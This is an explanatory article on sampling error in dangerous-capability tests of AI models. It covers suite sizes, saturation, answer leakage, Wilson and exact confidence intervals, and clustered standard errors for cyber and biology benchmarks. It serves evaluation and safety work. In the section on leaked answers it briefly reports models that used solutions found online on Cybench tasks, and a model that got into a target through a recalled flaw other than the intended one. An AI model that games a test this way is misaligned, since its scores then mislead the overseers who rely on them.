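# Small item counts and sampling error in dangerous-capability tests of AI models

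## What do dangerous-capability tests contain, and why are many of them so small?

A dangerous-capability test suite is a set of tasks or questions that test whether an AI model has a skill that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or troubleshooting laboratory work with pathogens. AI developers run these suites before they release a model, and government institutes, nonprofits and specialist firms run their own. The results help developers decide on safeguards, including which requests to block, who gets access to the model and how closely to guard its files. Many suites have only tens of items, and the hardest tier, which often matters most to those decisions, may have five or seven. A percentage computed from so few items is imprecise for much the same reason that a poll of 40 voters is.

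### What the suites test, and who runs them

Most cyber suites use either capture-the-flag challenges or cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, which proves that the break-in worked. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model attempts a multi-step attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses both. One of its ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that humans would need about 20 hours to complete them.

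Biology test suites rely heavily on wet-lab troubleshooting questions, which describe a failed laboratory procedure and ask why it failed and how to fix it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains why. If experts believe that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stops novices from making a biological weapon, then a model that supplies the skill removes a bottleneck, and testers should look for that skill in particular. Developers also use broader question banks, including the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which covers knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber misuse. The most realistic option is a trial in which novices attempt a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, some with the model and some without it.

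Large developers run test suites themselves and also give unreleased models to outside testers. The security company Irregular tests the models' hacking skill, and the nonprofit SecureBio tests them on biology. METR, another nonprofit, estimates the length of software tasks a model can finish on its own, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI makes similar estimates for hacking tasks, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that these are partly meant to inform how governments prepare.

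### From one run to a danger threshold

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a public suite of capture-the-flag challenges from four hacking competitions. In one challenge, for example, a web server hides a string behind a login page that asks for a one-time password. The model receives a short statement of the goal and a copy of the server's files, with a dummy string in place of the real one. It issues commands and reads the output until it submits an answer or uses up its permitted steps. It scores 1 for submitting the right string and 0 otherwise.

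The challenge is one *item*, and one complete attempt at it is a *run*. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model can succeed in one run and fail in the next, and testers often run an item several times. If a model finds the string in three runs out of ten, its estimated *pass@1*, the chance of solving the item in a single attempt, is 30%. The suite's *score* is the average of these estimates over all the items.

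Some testers report *pass@k* instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 30%, this gives 83% for five attempts and 97% for ten. The same model can therefore score 30% or 97% on the same item, depending on whether the tester reports the result for one attempt or ten. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses both kinds of figure. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.) For capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI ran each item 16 times and reported pass@12. For CVE-Bench, a suite of web applications with known flaws, it ran each item three times and reported pass@1 because it wanted to measure consistency.

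A *danger threshold* is the level of capability, rather than the score on a suite, at which a developer's policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. No capture-the-flag suite measures that directly. OpenAI instead gives each suite a score to compare results with, which it calls an indicative threshold. For one set of wet-lab troubleshooting questions, this is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with PhDs who took the test. Testers would average the 30% from the login item above with the scores on the other items, then compare the average with an indicative threshold.

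Deciding a model's capability level from its test scores takes judgement. In March 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in cyber because the model reached the threshold scores on all three of the company's test suites, although OpenAI said it could not be certain the model had the capability. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed that verdict the next month, based on automated suites and trials in which the company's own experts watched the model attack a real browser and a real operating system. In biology, Astra fell short of the threshold score on each of four prediction tests, and OpenAI concluded that the model did not need Critical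 safeguards. OpenAI says the thresholds for three of those four tests were difficult to choose, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

### How many items the suites hold

Item counts vary between suites, and sometimes between two uses of the same suite. AISI's capture-the-flag suite, which the institute calls its narrow cyber tasks, had 95 items according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, while The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* gives 70 for a later comparison. CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of long attack scenarios, had 11 items in OpenAI's March card and 10 in Irregular's September account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

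| Suite | What an item is | Items | Runs per item | Year | Count from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | capture-the-flag challenge | 40 | varies by tester | 2024 | Zhang and colleagues |
| AISI narrow cyber tasks | capture-the-flag challenge | 95 | 5 | 2026 | Digital Watch; runs from AISI |
| AISI cyber ranges | simulated network | 2 | 10 | 2026 | AISI |
| OpenAI cyber range | attack scenario | 15 | 16 | 2026 | OpenAI |
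| CVE-Bench | flawed web application | 40 (OpenAI ran 34) | 3 | 2026 | OpenAI |
| Atomic Challenges | single hacking task | 22 | — | 2026 | Irregular |
| CyScenarioBench | long attack scenario | 10 | — | 2026 | Irregular |
| FrontierCyber | real software or hardware target | 226 | — | 2026 | Irregular |
| Sandbox Bench | capture-the-flag challenge | 22 | — | 2026 | OpenAI |
| ExploitBench | known browser-engine flaw | 41 | 5 | 2026 | OpenAI |
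| SEC-bench Pro | known browser-engine flaw | 183 | — | 2026 | OpenAI |
| SRE-Bench | program to reverse-engineer | 262 | 4 | 2026 | OpenAI |
| ExploitGym | known software flaw | 869 | — | 2026 | OpenAI |
| Virology Capabilities Test | virology troubleshooting question | 322 | — | 2026 | OpenAI |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | troubleshooting question, published protocol | 108 | — | 2026 | OpenAI |
| Tacit knowledge set | multiple-choice question | 60 | — | 2026 | OpenAI |
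| TroubleshootingBench | troubleshooting question, unpublished protocol | 156 | — | 2026 | OpenAI |

A dash marks a suite whose description gives no number of runs. Nine of the 17 suites have 60 items or fewer, and five have more than 180. ExploitGym has more than twenty times as many items as Cybench. The list is a selection, so these proportions are weak evidence about dangerous-capability tests in general.

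The overall item count also makes most suites look larger than they are in use, because testers usually also want to know how a model does on hard items or on one kind of target, and only part of the suite tests that. In a group of n items, each additional item solved raises the score by 100/n percentage points. Sandbox Bench has 22 items, so one item is worth 4.5 points overall. OpenAI also reports the suite by type of target, in groups of fourteen, five and three, and one item in the smallest group is worth 33 points. Irregular's 22 Atomic Challenges consisted of 17 medium items and 5 hard ones when OpenAI reported on them in March. Even FrontierCyber, with 226 items, has only seven in its top tier, which Irregular calls Elite.

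AISI's 95 tasks fall into four tiers of difficulty, with an average of about 24 per tier. The expert tier probably has 21 tasks, judging by the pass rates Digital Watch gives for four models (71.4%, 68.6%, 52.4% and 48.6%). Each rate matches a whole number of successes out of 105, the total that five runs on each of 21 tasks would produce, although 42 tasks would also fit. When AISI estimates the length of hacking task a model can complete, its longer estimates rest on only six tasks, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more.

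A tier label is a prediction of an item's difficulty, and models' results do not always match it. Irregular groups FrontierCyber by predicted difficulty, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones.

A test can also have fewer useful items than its total suggests, because an item that every model solves, or that none does, can't distinguish between models. Of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range, all four models in the March card passed seven, and every model that attempted either of two others failed it. The models' ranking therefore depended entirely on the other six scenarios.

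### Why the counts stay low

Many dangerous-capability tests are small partly because experts have to write the items. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to transcribe laboratory protocols they had personally used, and to alter several steps of any protocol they had adapted from a publication. The scientists wrote three questions from each protocol, other experts reviewed the result, and 12 more took the test to provide a human score. This produced 52 protocols and 156 questions. The Virology Capabilities Test needed PhD-level virologists to write and review its questions and 36 virologists to answer them. Cyber suites also need experts when testers want to know how long a task takes a person. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its narrow tasks, relied on expert estimates for the rest, and has only a few human timings for its six longest. OpenAI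 does not attribute the figure of 156 to a shortage of authors, but every further question would need an author, a reviewer and some experts to answer it, and few people are qualified for any of these jobs.

Secrecy probably also keeps these tests small, though the sources document only the secrecy, not its effect on size. OpenAI built its 60 tacit-knowledge questions with a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, and has never published them, so that models cannot learn the answers in training. It also withholds the details of Sandbox Bench, because all but one of the software flaws in it were unknown to the software's makers. A closed suite cannot draw on volunteer authors, and two organisations with closed suites cannot easily pool their items. Zhang and colleagues made Cybench public partly because the challenge sets of AISI and OpenAI were closed, so nobody else could run them.

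Test items also have to work. Competition challenges often come with many files and several servers, and Zhang and colleagues found that many could not be built or solved. They wrote a solution script for each of their 40 tasks and run the scripts automatically to confirm that every task can still be solved. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench items because it had trouble moving the suite onto its own infrastructure. It also dropped a set of 20 questions on AI research skill from its cards after a review found that some had no solution under test conditions. Removing faulty items improves a suite but also shrinks it, which matters more when the suite starts with only 40.

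Cost limits the number of long items. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of about a word or less, and testers pay for each one. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a cyber range, so ten attempts at a single range can use a billion. Its budget for each narrow task is 2.5 million tokens, so five runs of all 95 tasks can use about 1.2 billion. One range can therefore cost nearly as much as the whole narrow suite. Smaller budgets would save money but miss part of what a model can do. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, found that recent models solve more tasks when given more tokens.

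Time is also a constraint. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. In OpenAI's browser trial, one model needed 29 hours for its first success and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. The Forum says trials with human novices are so expensive that running one for every model may not be feasible. It also notes that developers may start with a subset of a large benchmark and move to the full set only if the early results look worrying. A score can therefore be based on fewer items than the benchmark contains.

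The best-documented cause is that testers keep discarding items. A suite is saturated when models solve nearly everything in it, and its results then provide little information about the next model. Beginner-level suites became saturated early. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* describes one of them, InterCode-CTF, as a set of beginner challenges from the PicoCTF competition. Zhang and colleagues responded by choosing professional-level challenges, the hardest of which took the fastest human team almost 25 hours. Replacement suites also saturate quickly. OpenAI based its High verdict in March 2026 on three suites, and by September it had retired two of them, its own capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, as saturated. It is considering doing the same with TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge set. AISI caps tokens to keep its narrow suite usable, because without the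 cap models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a time estimate.

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that recent models had mostly saturated the firm's single-task tests, including those rated hard, and gives this as a reason for moving to scenarios. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* defines an atomic task as one focused problem, a single step in an operation that might take an expert weeks or months. Replacing atomic tasks with whole operations makes a test more realistic but tends to reduce the number of items. For example, there are 22 Atomic Challenges but 10 scenarios in CyScenarioBench.

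Leaked answers also spoil items. NIST, the US standards institute, examined transcripts of models attempting the 40 Cybench tasks and found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases and o3, another OpenAI model, in one. Zhang and colleagues had tried to limit leakage by choosing challenges from 2022 to 2024, nearly half of them newer than the training data of almost every model they tested. This doesn't protect against leakage to later models, which train on later text. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of old flaws inflated the result. On one item, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and got in through a different one that it recalled. OpenAI has since built a second version from flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended.

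The large suites avoid some of this work by adapting existing material or making variants. ExploitGym builds its 869 items from software flaws that are already known and reproducible, and software does the scoring. But because the flaws are on the public record, they may also be in a model's training data. SRE-Bench avoids that risk by using privately written programs, which it compiles and protects in different ways to make 262 items. These items come from only 19 programs, though, so a model that understands one program has an advantage on all of its variants.

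## How wide is the error bar on a score from a few dozen items?

Suppose a model solves 7 of the 40 items in a cyber suite, a score of 17.5%. On 40 other items of the same kind, it might have solved 5 or 11. An error bar shows how far the score could plausibly be from the model's true success rate. The simplest case has one model, one run per item and independent items, meaning that success on one item doesn't change the chance of success on another. Related items and repeated runs change the width of the error bar, and later sections cover them.

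The *true rate*, p, is the share of items the model would solve across the *item universe*, the imagined full population of tasks from which the suite's items are sampled. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise treats the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen population. Real suites only approximate random sampling, because their developers choose the items deliberately, as Cybench's did. An error bar therefore covers chance variation in which items were drawn, but not the possibility that testers chose the wrong kind of item.

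### The standard error of a score

Each item scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average result is p. A success is 1 − p above that average and a failure is p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent results add up, so the total number of successes over n items has variance np(1 − p). The score is that total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the score and the true rate:

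SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Testers don't know p, so they use the measured score in its place. For a score of 7 out of 40, the standard error is √(0.175 × 0.825/40) = 0.060, or 6.0 percentage points.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because the error shrinks with the square root of n. At the same score, the standard error would fall from 6.0 points with 40 items to 3.0 with 160 and 1.5 with 640. That is a lot of work for the added precision when every new item needs an expert author and reviewer. The standard error is also largest at a score of 50%, where 40 items give 7.9 points, and shrinks towards 0% and 100%.

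A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows this curve. For a score of 7 out of 40, the normal interval is 17.5% ± 11.8 points, or about 6% to 29%.

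### Correcting the normal interval

This interval is flawed because it uses one standard error, calculated at the measured score, for both ends. The true standard error depends on the true rate, so it is smaller at the bottom of the interval than at the top. As a result, the interval includes 6%, even though a model with that true rate would solve seven or more of 40 items less than 1% of the time, and excludes 31%, even though a model with that rate would solve seven or fewer about 4% of the time.

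The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, uses a separate standard error for each candidate value of p. It keeps every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the measured score, p̂:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n, where z = 1.96.

This is a quadratic in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 7 of 40, the interval is about 9% to 32%, which is no wider than the normal interval but sits about three points higher. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes a shortcut, due to Agresti and Coull, that gives nearly the same answer by hand. It adds two successes and two failures to the data, then applies the normal formula. Treating 7 of 40 as 9 of 44 gives 8.5% to 32.4%.

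95% Wilson intervals for other suite sizes and scores, rounded to whole percentages, are:

| Items | Score 0% | Score 10% | Score 30% | Score 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0–28% | 2–40% | 11–60% | 24–76% |
| 20 | 0–16% | 3–30% | 15–52% | 30–70% |
| 40 | 0–9% | 4–23% | 18–45% | 35–65% |
| 100 | 0–4% | 6–17% | 22–40% | 40–60% |
| 300 | 0–1% | 7–14% | 25–35% | 44–56% |

Intervals for scores above 50% mirror those for scores below it, so a score of 90% on 40 items has an interval of 77% to 96%. With ten items, the size of Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a model that scores 50% could have a true success rate on such tasks anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. Even with 300 items, the interval for a score near 50% is more than ten percentage points wide.

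### Scores of 0% and 100%

If a model solves nothing, p̂ is 0 and so is the estimated standard error. The normal interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which implies that the model would never succeed, even if it was tested on only five items. Similarly, a perfect score gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Scores just above zero give a negative lower limit, which happens in a suite of 40 items when the model solves one, two or three.

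*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025; CLT stands for central limit theorem) found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how language models respond in different deployments, had 30 responses per condition, so it used Wilson intervals. For a behaviour that appeared in none of the 30, the interval was 0% to 11.4%.

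The normal interval has zero width when a model solves no items, so it misses the true rate too often. A model with a true rate of 5% solves none of 40 items about 13% of the time, and each time the interval is 0% to 0%. The method's *coverage*, the share of its intervals that contain the true value, therefore can't exceed about 87% in this case.

### What a model's failures rule out

After a score of zero, testers mostly want to know how high the true rate could still be. The exact answer needs no bell curve. A model with true rate p fails n independent items in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

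(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Items, none solved | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

With about 20 items or more, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper bound for a score of 0%. The one-sided bounds are a little lower than the Wilson limits because they allow the full 5% error on one side, whereas a two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end.

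These bounds do rule out a lot. A model that could solve half of all such tasks would fail ten in a row only about once in a thousand tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this point about tests for harmful outputs, arguing that critics are wrong to dismiss clean results altogether. Kaur calculates that if 1% of outputs are harmful, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing none below 5%. At a rate of 0.1%, the same formula requires about 3,000 prompts, far more than most dangerous-capability suites contain.

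One verified success refutes the claim that a model "cannot" do something, but no number of failures can prove it, because some success rate above zero always fits the data. Kaur adds that a score of zero is almost no evidence about whether another way of prompting the model would have worked. At 95% confidence, a score of 0 out of 40 supports only the claim that the model solves less than about 7% of items like these with the prompts, tools and token budget that the testers used. A score of zero on a top tier of seven items, such as FrontierCyber's Elite tier, would be consistent with any success rate up to 35%.

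The formula also works for repeated attempts at one item, but the bound then applies only to that item. *REIN* (2026), a paper on training models to recognise their limits, gives the example of a model that fails all 16 attempts at a question, which puts its chance of solving that question below 13.4% with 90% confidence.

How reassuring a 7% bound is depends on how many chances an attacker has. If the true success rate were at the bound, ten independent attempts on new targets would produce at least one success 53% of the time. For operations with several steps, the risk also depends on what the model loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works this out for tasks in which a model must pass milestones in a fixed order and testers start it from a prepared state at each one.

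In one example, a model fails ten times at each of four milestones in a test. If every failure in deployment sends the model back to the start, these results support, with 97.5% confidence, a limit of 1% on its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the 1% limit holds for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the model is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the test, which cannot be checked from the test itself.

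### Other intervals, and how to choose

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* extends the exact calculation to any score. It excludes a candidate rate if, at that rate, a score at least as high as the observed one would occur less than 2.5% of the time, or a score at least as low would. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate. Because a model solves a whole number of items, coverage usually can't be exactly 95% and is higher instead, which makes the interval wider. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes that statisticians often regard the method as the "gold standard" but generally find it too conservative unless n is quite large.

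The *Beta-Bernoulli interval* is Bayesian, so it starts from a stated belief about p, called a prior, and updates it with the data. The usual prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After S successes on n items, the updated belief is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval is its middle 95%. Given the prior, testers can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the interval. A confidence interval doesn't support that statement, because its 95% describes how often intervals built the same way would contain the true rate over repeated samples. However, testers have to defend their choice of prior. On a suite of very hard items, few testers would think a 90% success rate as likely as a 1% rate before seeing any results.

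| Method | 7 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 5.7–29.3% | 0–0% |
| Wilson | 8.7–32.0% | 0–8.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 7.3–32.8% | 0–8.8% |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 8.8–32.1% | 0.1–8.6% |

Apart from the normal interval, the methods differ by less than two points, so avoiding the normal formula matters much more than which of the others is used. Wilson is a sensible default for reporting a score. It needs no prior, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that statisticians often recommend it for general use, while the normal interval's coverage is too erratic for that.

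Clopper-Pearson suits a safety claim, where being wrong more than 5% of the time would be worse than a slightly wide interval. It is also the better choice for a one-sided bound. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) found that, for one-sided bounds with 20 trials, Wilson's coverage was slightly too high at low true rates and well below target at rates near 100%. The Beta-Bernoulli method is useful when testers want to state a probability or plan to build a larger model of the data.

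The *bootstrap*, a popular alternative, does badly here. It draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much the average varies. If every observed result is a failure, every new sample is too, so the interval has zero width again. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests of 15 to 100 items and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. For a single score on pass-or-fail items, he recommends the Wilson interval. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That cutoff is stricter than necessary for a single pass-or-fail score, since the Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds even for seven items, although the interval is very wide.

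### How often the intervals are right

An interval's coverage can't be checked on a real suite, where the true rate is unknown, so Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with true rates they had set themselves. They drew 100 rates uniformly between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 tests. Every item was an independent success or failure. They calculated intervals by each method at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how many contained the true rate. The results barely changed across five runs of the experiment with different random seeds.

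Bowyer and colleagues found that normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely, especially in the smallest tests. Even at 100 items, nominal 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The normal intervals were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals came close to their nominal coverage at all four test sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

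The 92.5% is an average over all true rates. But *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018), which also examined samples of 100, found that the normal interval's coverage approaches zero as the true rate nears 0% or 100%. For instance, a model with a true rate of 1% solves none of 100 items 37% of the time, and the normal interval then always misses the true rate. This problem most affects the hardest tiers of dangerous-capability suites, where success is rare. For samples of 20, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* puts average coverage at 85.1% for the normal interval and 95.3% for the Wilson interval.

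The main experiment favours the Beta-Bernoulli method because it draws true rates from the same flat distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore ran further simulations with true rates that clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small tests, though the problem faded quickly as items were added. For a safety test, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow. Wilson's good result doesn't depend on a prior. Arawjo's simulations also support it, using a different set of 12 true rates, from 2% to 98%, and small samples from real benchmark results.

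### When the normal formula is good enough

Miller recommends the normal formula, but for tests with "a large number of questions", and the benchmarks in his opening example have between 164 and 5,000. He also suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, a figure from a calculation about comparing two models. At such sizes, the choice of method makes little difference to the interval for most scores. For 30% on 300 items, the normal interval is 24.8% to 35.2% and the Wilson interval is 25.1% to 35.4%.

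Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal formula works for thousands of items, but they dispute its use as a default. They argue that whether a sample is large enough depends on the circumstances and is hard to know in advance, while the alternatives are just as easy to apply and perform no worse on large tests. That argument is convincing for pass-or-fail items with one run each. The number of items alone can't show whether the formula is suitable, because a score of 0 out of 300 still has a normal interval of zero width. Habit may explain why the formula persists, since *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) found only a handful of introductory and intermediate textbooks that teach the Wilson interval or its adjusted version.

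Miller's approach is more useful when an item's score can be a fraction, as with partial credit or an average over several runs. He then calculates the standard error from the spread of the item scores instead of from p(1 − p). Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals don't apply directly to such scores. Chandrahas (2026) offers both intervals for pass-or-fail scores in *evalci*, a software library for analysing test results, but warns that they assume independent items.

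Most of the suites described earlier are small enough for Bowyer and colleagues' advice to apply, while ExploitGym, with 869 items, is close to the size Miller has in mind. SRE-Bench looks large enough for either approach, but its items are variants of 19 programs. If a model tends to solve all or none of a program's variants, every interval in this section would be too narrow.

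## What changes when the items are related to one another?

The intervals so far treat every item as a separate piece of evidence. But in many dangerous-capability suites, several items share a source, such as a laboratory protocol, a program or a hacking competition. Statisticians call such a group of items a *cluster*. A model that answers one question about a protocol correctly is likely to answer the others correctly too, so each additional answer adds less information than the first. Clustering makes a score less precise, but it doesn't usually push the score up or down.

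### The design effect

Suppose a suite has 150 troubleshooting questions, three on each of 50 protocols, and a model answers 75 of them correctly. If the questions were independent, the model would be expected to get all three right or all three wrong on about 12 or 13 protocols. Suppose it instead gets all three right on 16 protocols and all three wrong on another 16. On those 32 protocols, most of the suite, testers learned no more from three questions than they would have from one.

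The *correlation within clusters*, ρ, measures how strong this tendency is. It is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between clusters. If ρ is 0, results on two questions about the same protocol are no more alike than results on two questions about different protocols. If ρ is 1, the model solves either every question in a cluster or none of them. In this example, ρ is about 0.5.

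With m items in a cluster, the number of successes in that cluster has variance mp(1 − p) from the items taken singly. Each item also pairs with the m − 1 others, and each of these pairings adds ρp(1 − p). The total is

mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in groups. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective item count*, the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

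effective items = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For 50 protocols with three questions each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the 150 items give the same precision as about 75 independent ones. The standard error at a score of 50% rises from 4.1 to 5.8 percentage points. The same suite would be equivalent to 125 independent items with ρ = 0.1, and to 50 with ρ = 1, one for each protocol.

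Writing more questions about the same protocols soon stops helping. The effective count can't exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ (100 in this example), however many questions each cluster has. Adding 50 new protocols with three questions each would raise the effective count from 75 to 150.

If clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends the average size as a reasonable stand-in for m. However, the average understates the design effect when one cluster is much larger than the rest. In a suite of 20 items, ten might come from one program and one from each of ten others. The average cluster size is 1.8, which gives a design effect of 1.4 with ρ = 0.5, equivalent to about 14 independent items. Counting the correlated pairs directly gives a design effect of 3.25, equivalent to about six independent items.

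### The clustered standard error

Testers don't need to know ρ if they have the result for each item. Miller recommends a *clustered standard error*, which estimates the effect from the results themselves:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)).

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on item i of cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of items in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If both scores in a pair are above average, or both below, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive and the error bar widens, but if one is above and the other below, the product is negative and the error bar narrows.

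In the example, each of the 32 protocols that the model got fully right or fully wrong adds 1.5 to the sum, and each of the other 18 subtracts 0.5, for a total of 39. Dividing 39 by 150² and adding the ordinary variance gives the clustered variance. Its square root is the clustered standard error, 5.8 points, which matches the result from the design effect.

### Clusters in real suites

The 50-protocol example closely resembles OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, which has 52 protocols with three questions each (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The table shows how much clustering could reduce the effective size of this suite and four other sets of tasks. The two values of ρ are assumptions, and the calculation treats clusters within a suite as equal in size.

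| Suite | Items | Clusters | Effective items if ρ = 0.1 | Effective items if ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions | 52 protocols | 130 | 78 |
| SRE-Bench | 262 programs to reverse-engineer | 19 original programs | 115 | 35 |
| Cybench | 40 challenges | 4 competitions | 21 | 7 |
| METR's software tasks | 228 tasks | 79 task families | 192 | 117 |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | 32 steps | 1 simulated network | 8 | 2 |

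SRE-Bench has more items than TroubleshootingBench, but its effective number of independent items would be smaller at either value of ρ. Its true ρ could well be high, since the items in each cluster are variants of one program.

The lower value is more plausible for Cybench because Zhang and colleagues chose tasks from six categories, including cryptography, web security and forensics, so two challenges from the same competition may have little in common beyond their organisers. However, challenges in the same category could also be related, so grouping by competition may miss some of the correlation.

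Whether competitions should count as clusters also depends on what testers want to claim. If the claim covers only challenges from these four competitions, the choice of competition adds no sampling error, because no other competition could have been in the sample. Testers do have to account for that choice if they want to make a claim about professional hacking challenges in general. This problem is more severe for InterCode-CTF, whose items all come from one platform, picoCTF, according to *HackWorld* (2025). Testers can't use its results to estimate how much scores vary between platforms, however many items it has.

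Different suites can also share items. *HackWorld*, a test of web hacking, takes eight of its challenges from Cybench and others from InterCode-CTF. A model that does well on both HackWorld and Cybench has therefore passed some of the same challenges twice.

METR's tasks, which include some in cybersecurity, come in labelled families. *Think Fast* (2026) counts 78 families among the 189 tasks of HCAST, one of METR's suites. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks. This stops one family from dominating the estimate, but it doesn't by itself make the error bar correct. For their own intervals, Nguyen and Fithian treat the 79 families, not the 228 tasks, as the independent units. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task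 hazards of AI agents*, similarly resamples whole families.

The steps of a simulated attack are also related because a model that gets stuck on one step may never reach the next. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a way around this. Meta tested four models on ten practice machines from the Hack The Box platform. When a model failed a step, testers gave it the output of a successful attempt and let it try the next one. The models completed 41% to 54% of the steps on average but did not fully compromise any machine. Steps on the same machine still share a target, however, so ten is the safer count of independent items.

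Meta has 12 templates for exploit challenges, and each can produce many versions with different memory layouts. It reports scores out of 12, which avoids presenting variants of a template as new evidence.

### How much clustering widens error bars in practice

Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three general language tests, two of reading comprehension (DROP and RACE-H) and one of mathematics in several languages (MGSM). The ratio is the clustered standard error divided by the ordinary one. The last two columns follow from the ratio, assuming clusters of equal size.

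| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ratio | Approximate ρ | Effective questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 0.5 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 1.88 | 0.3 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 0.1 | 2,890 |

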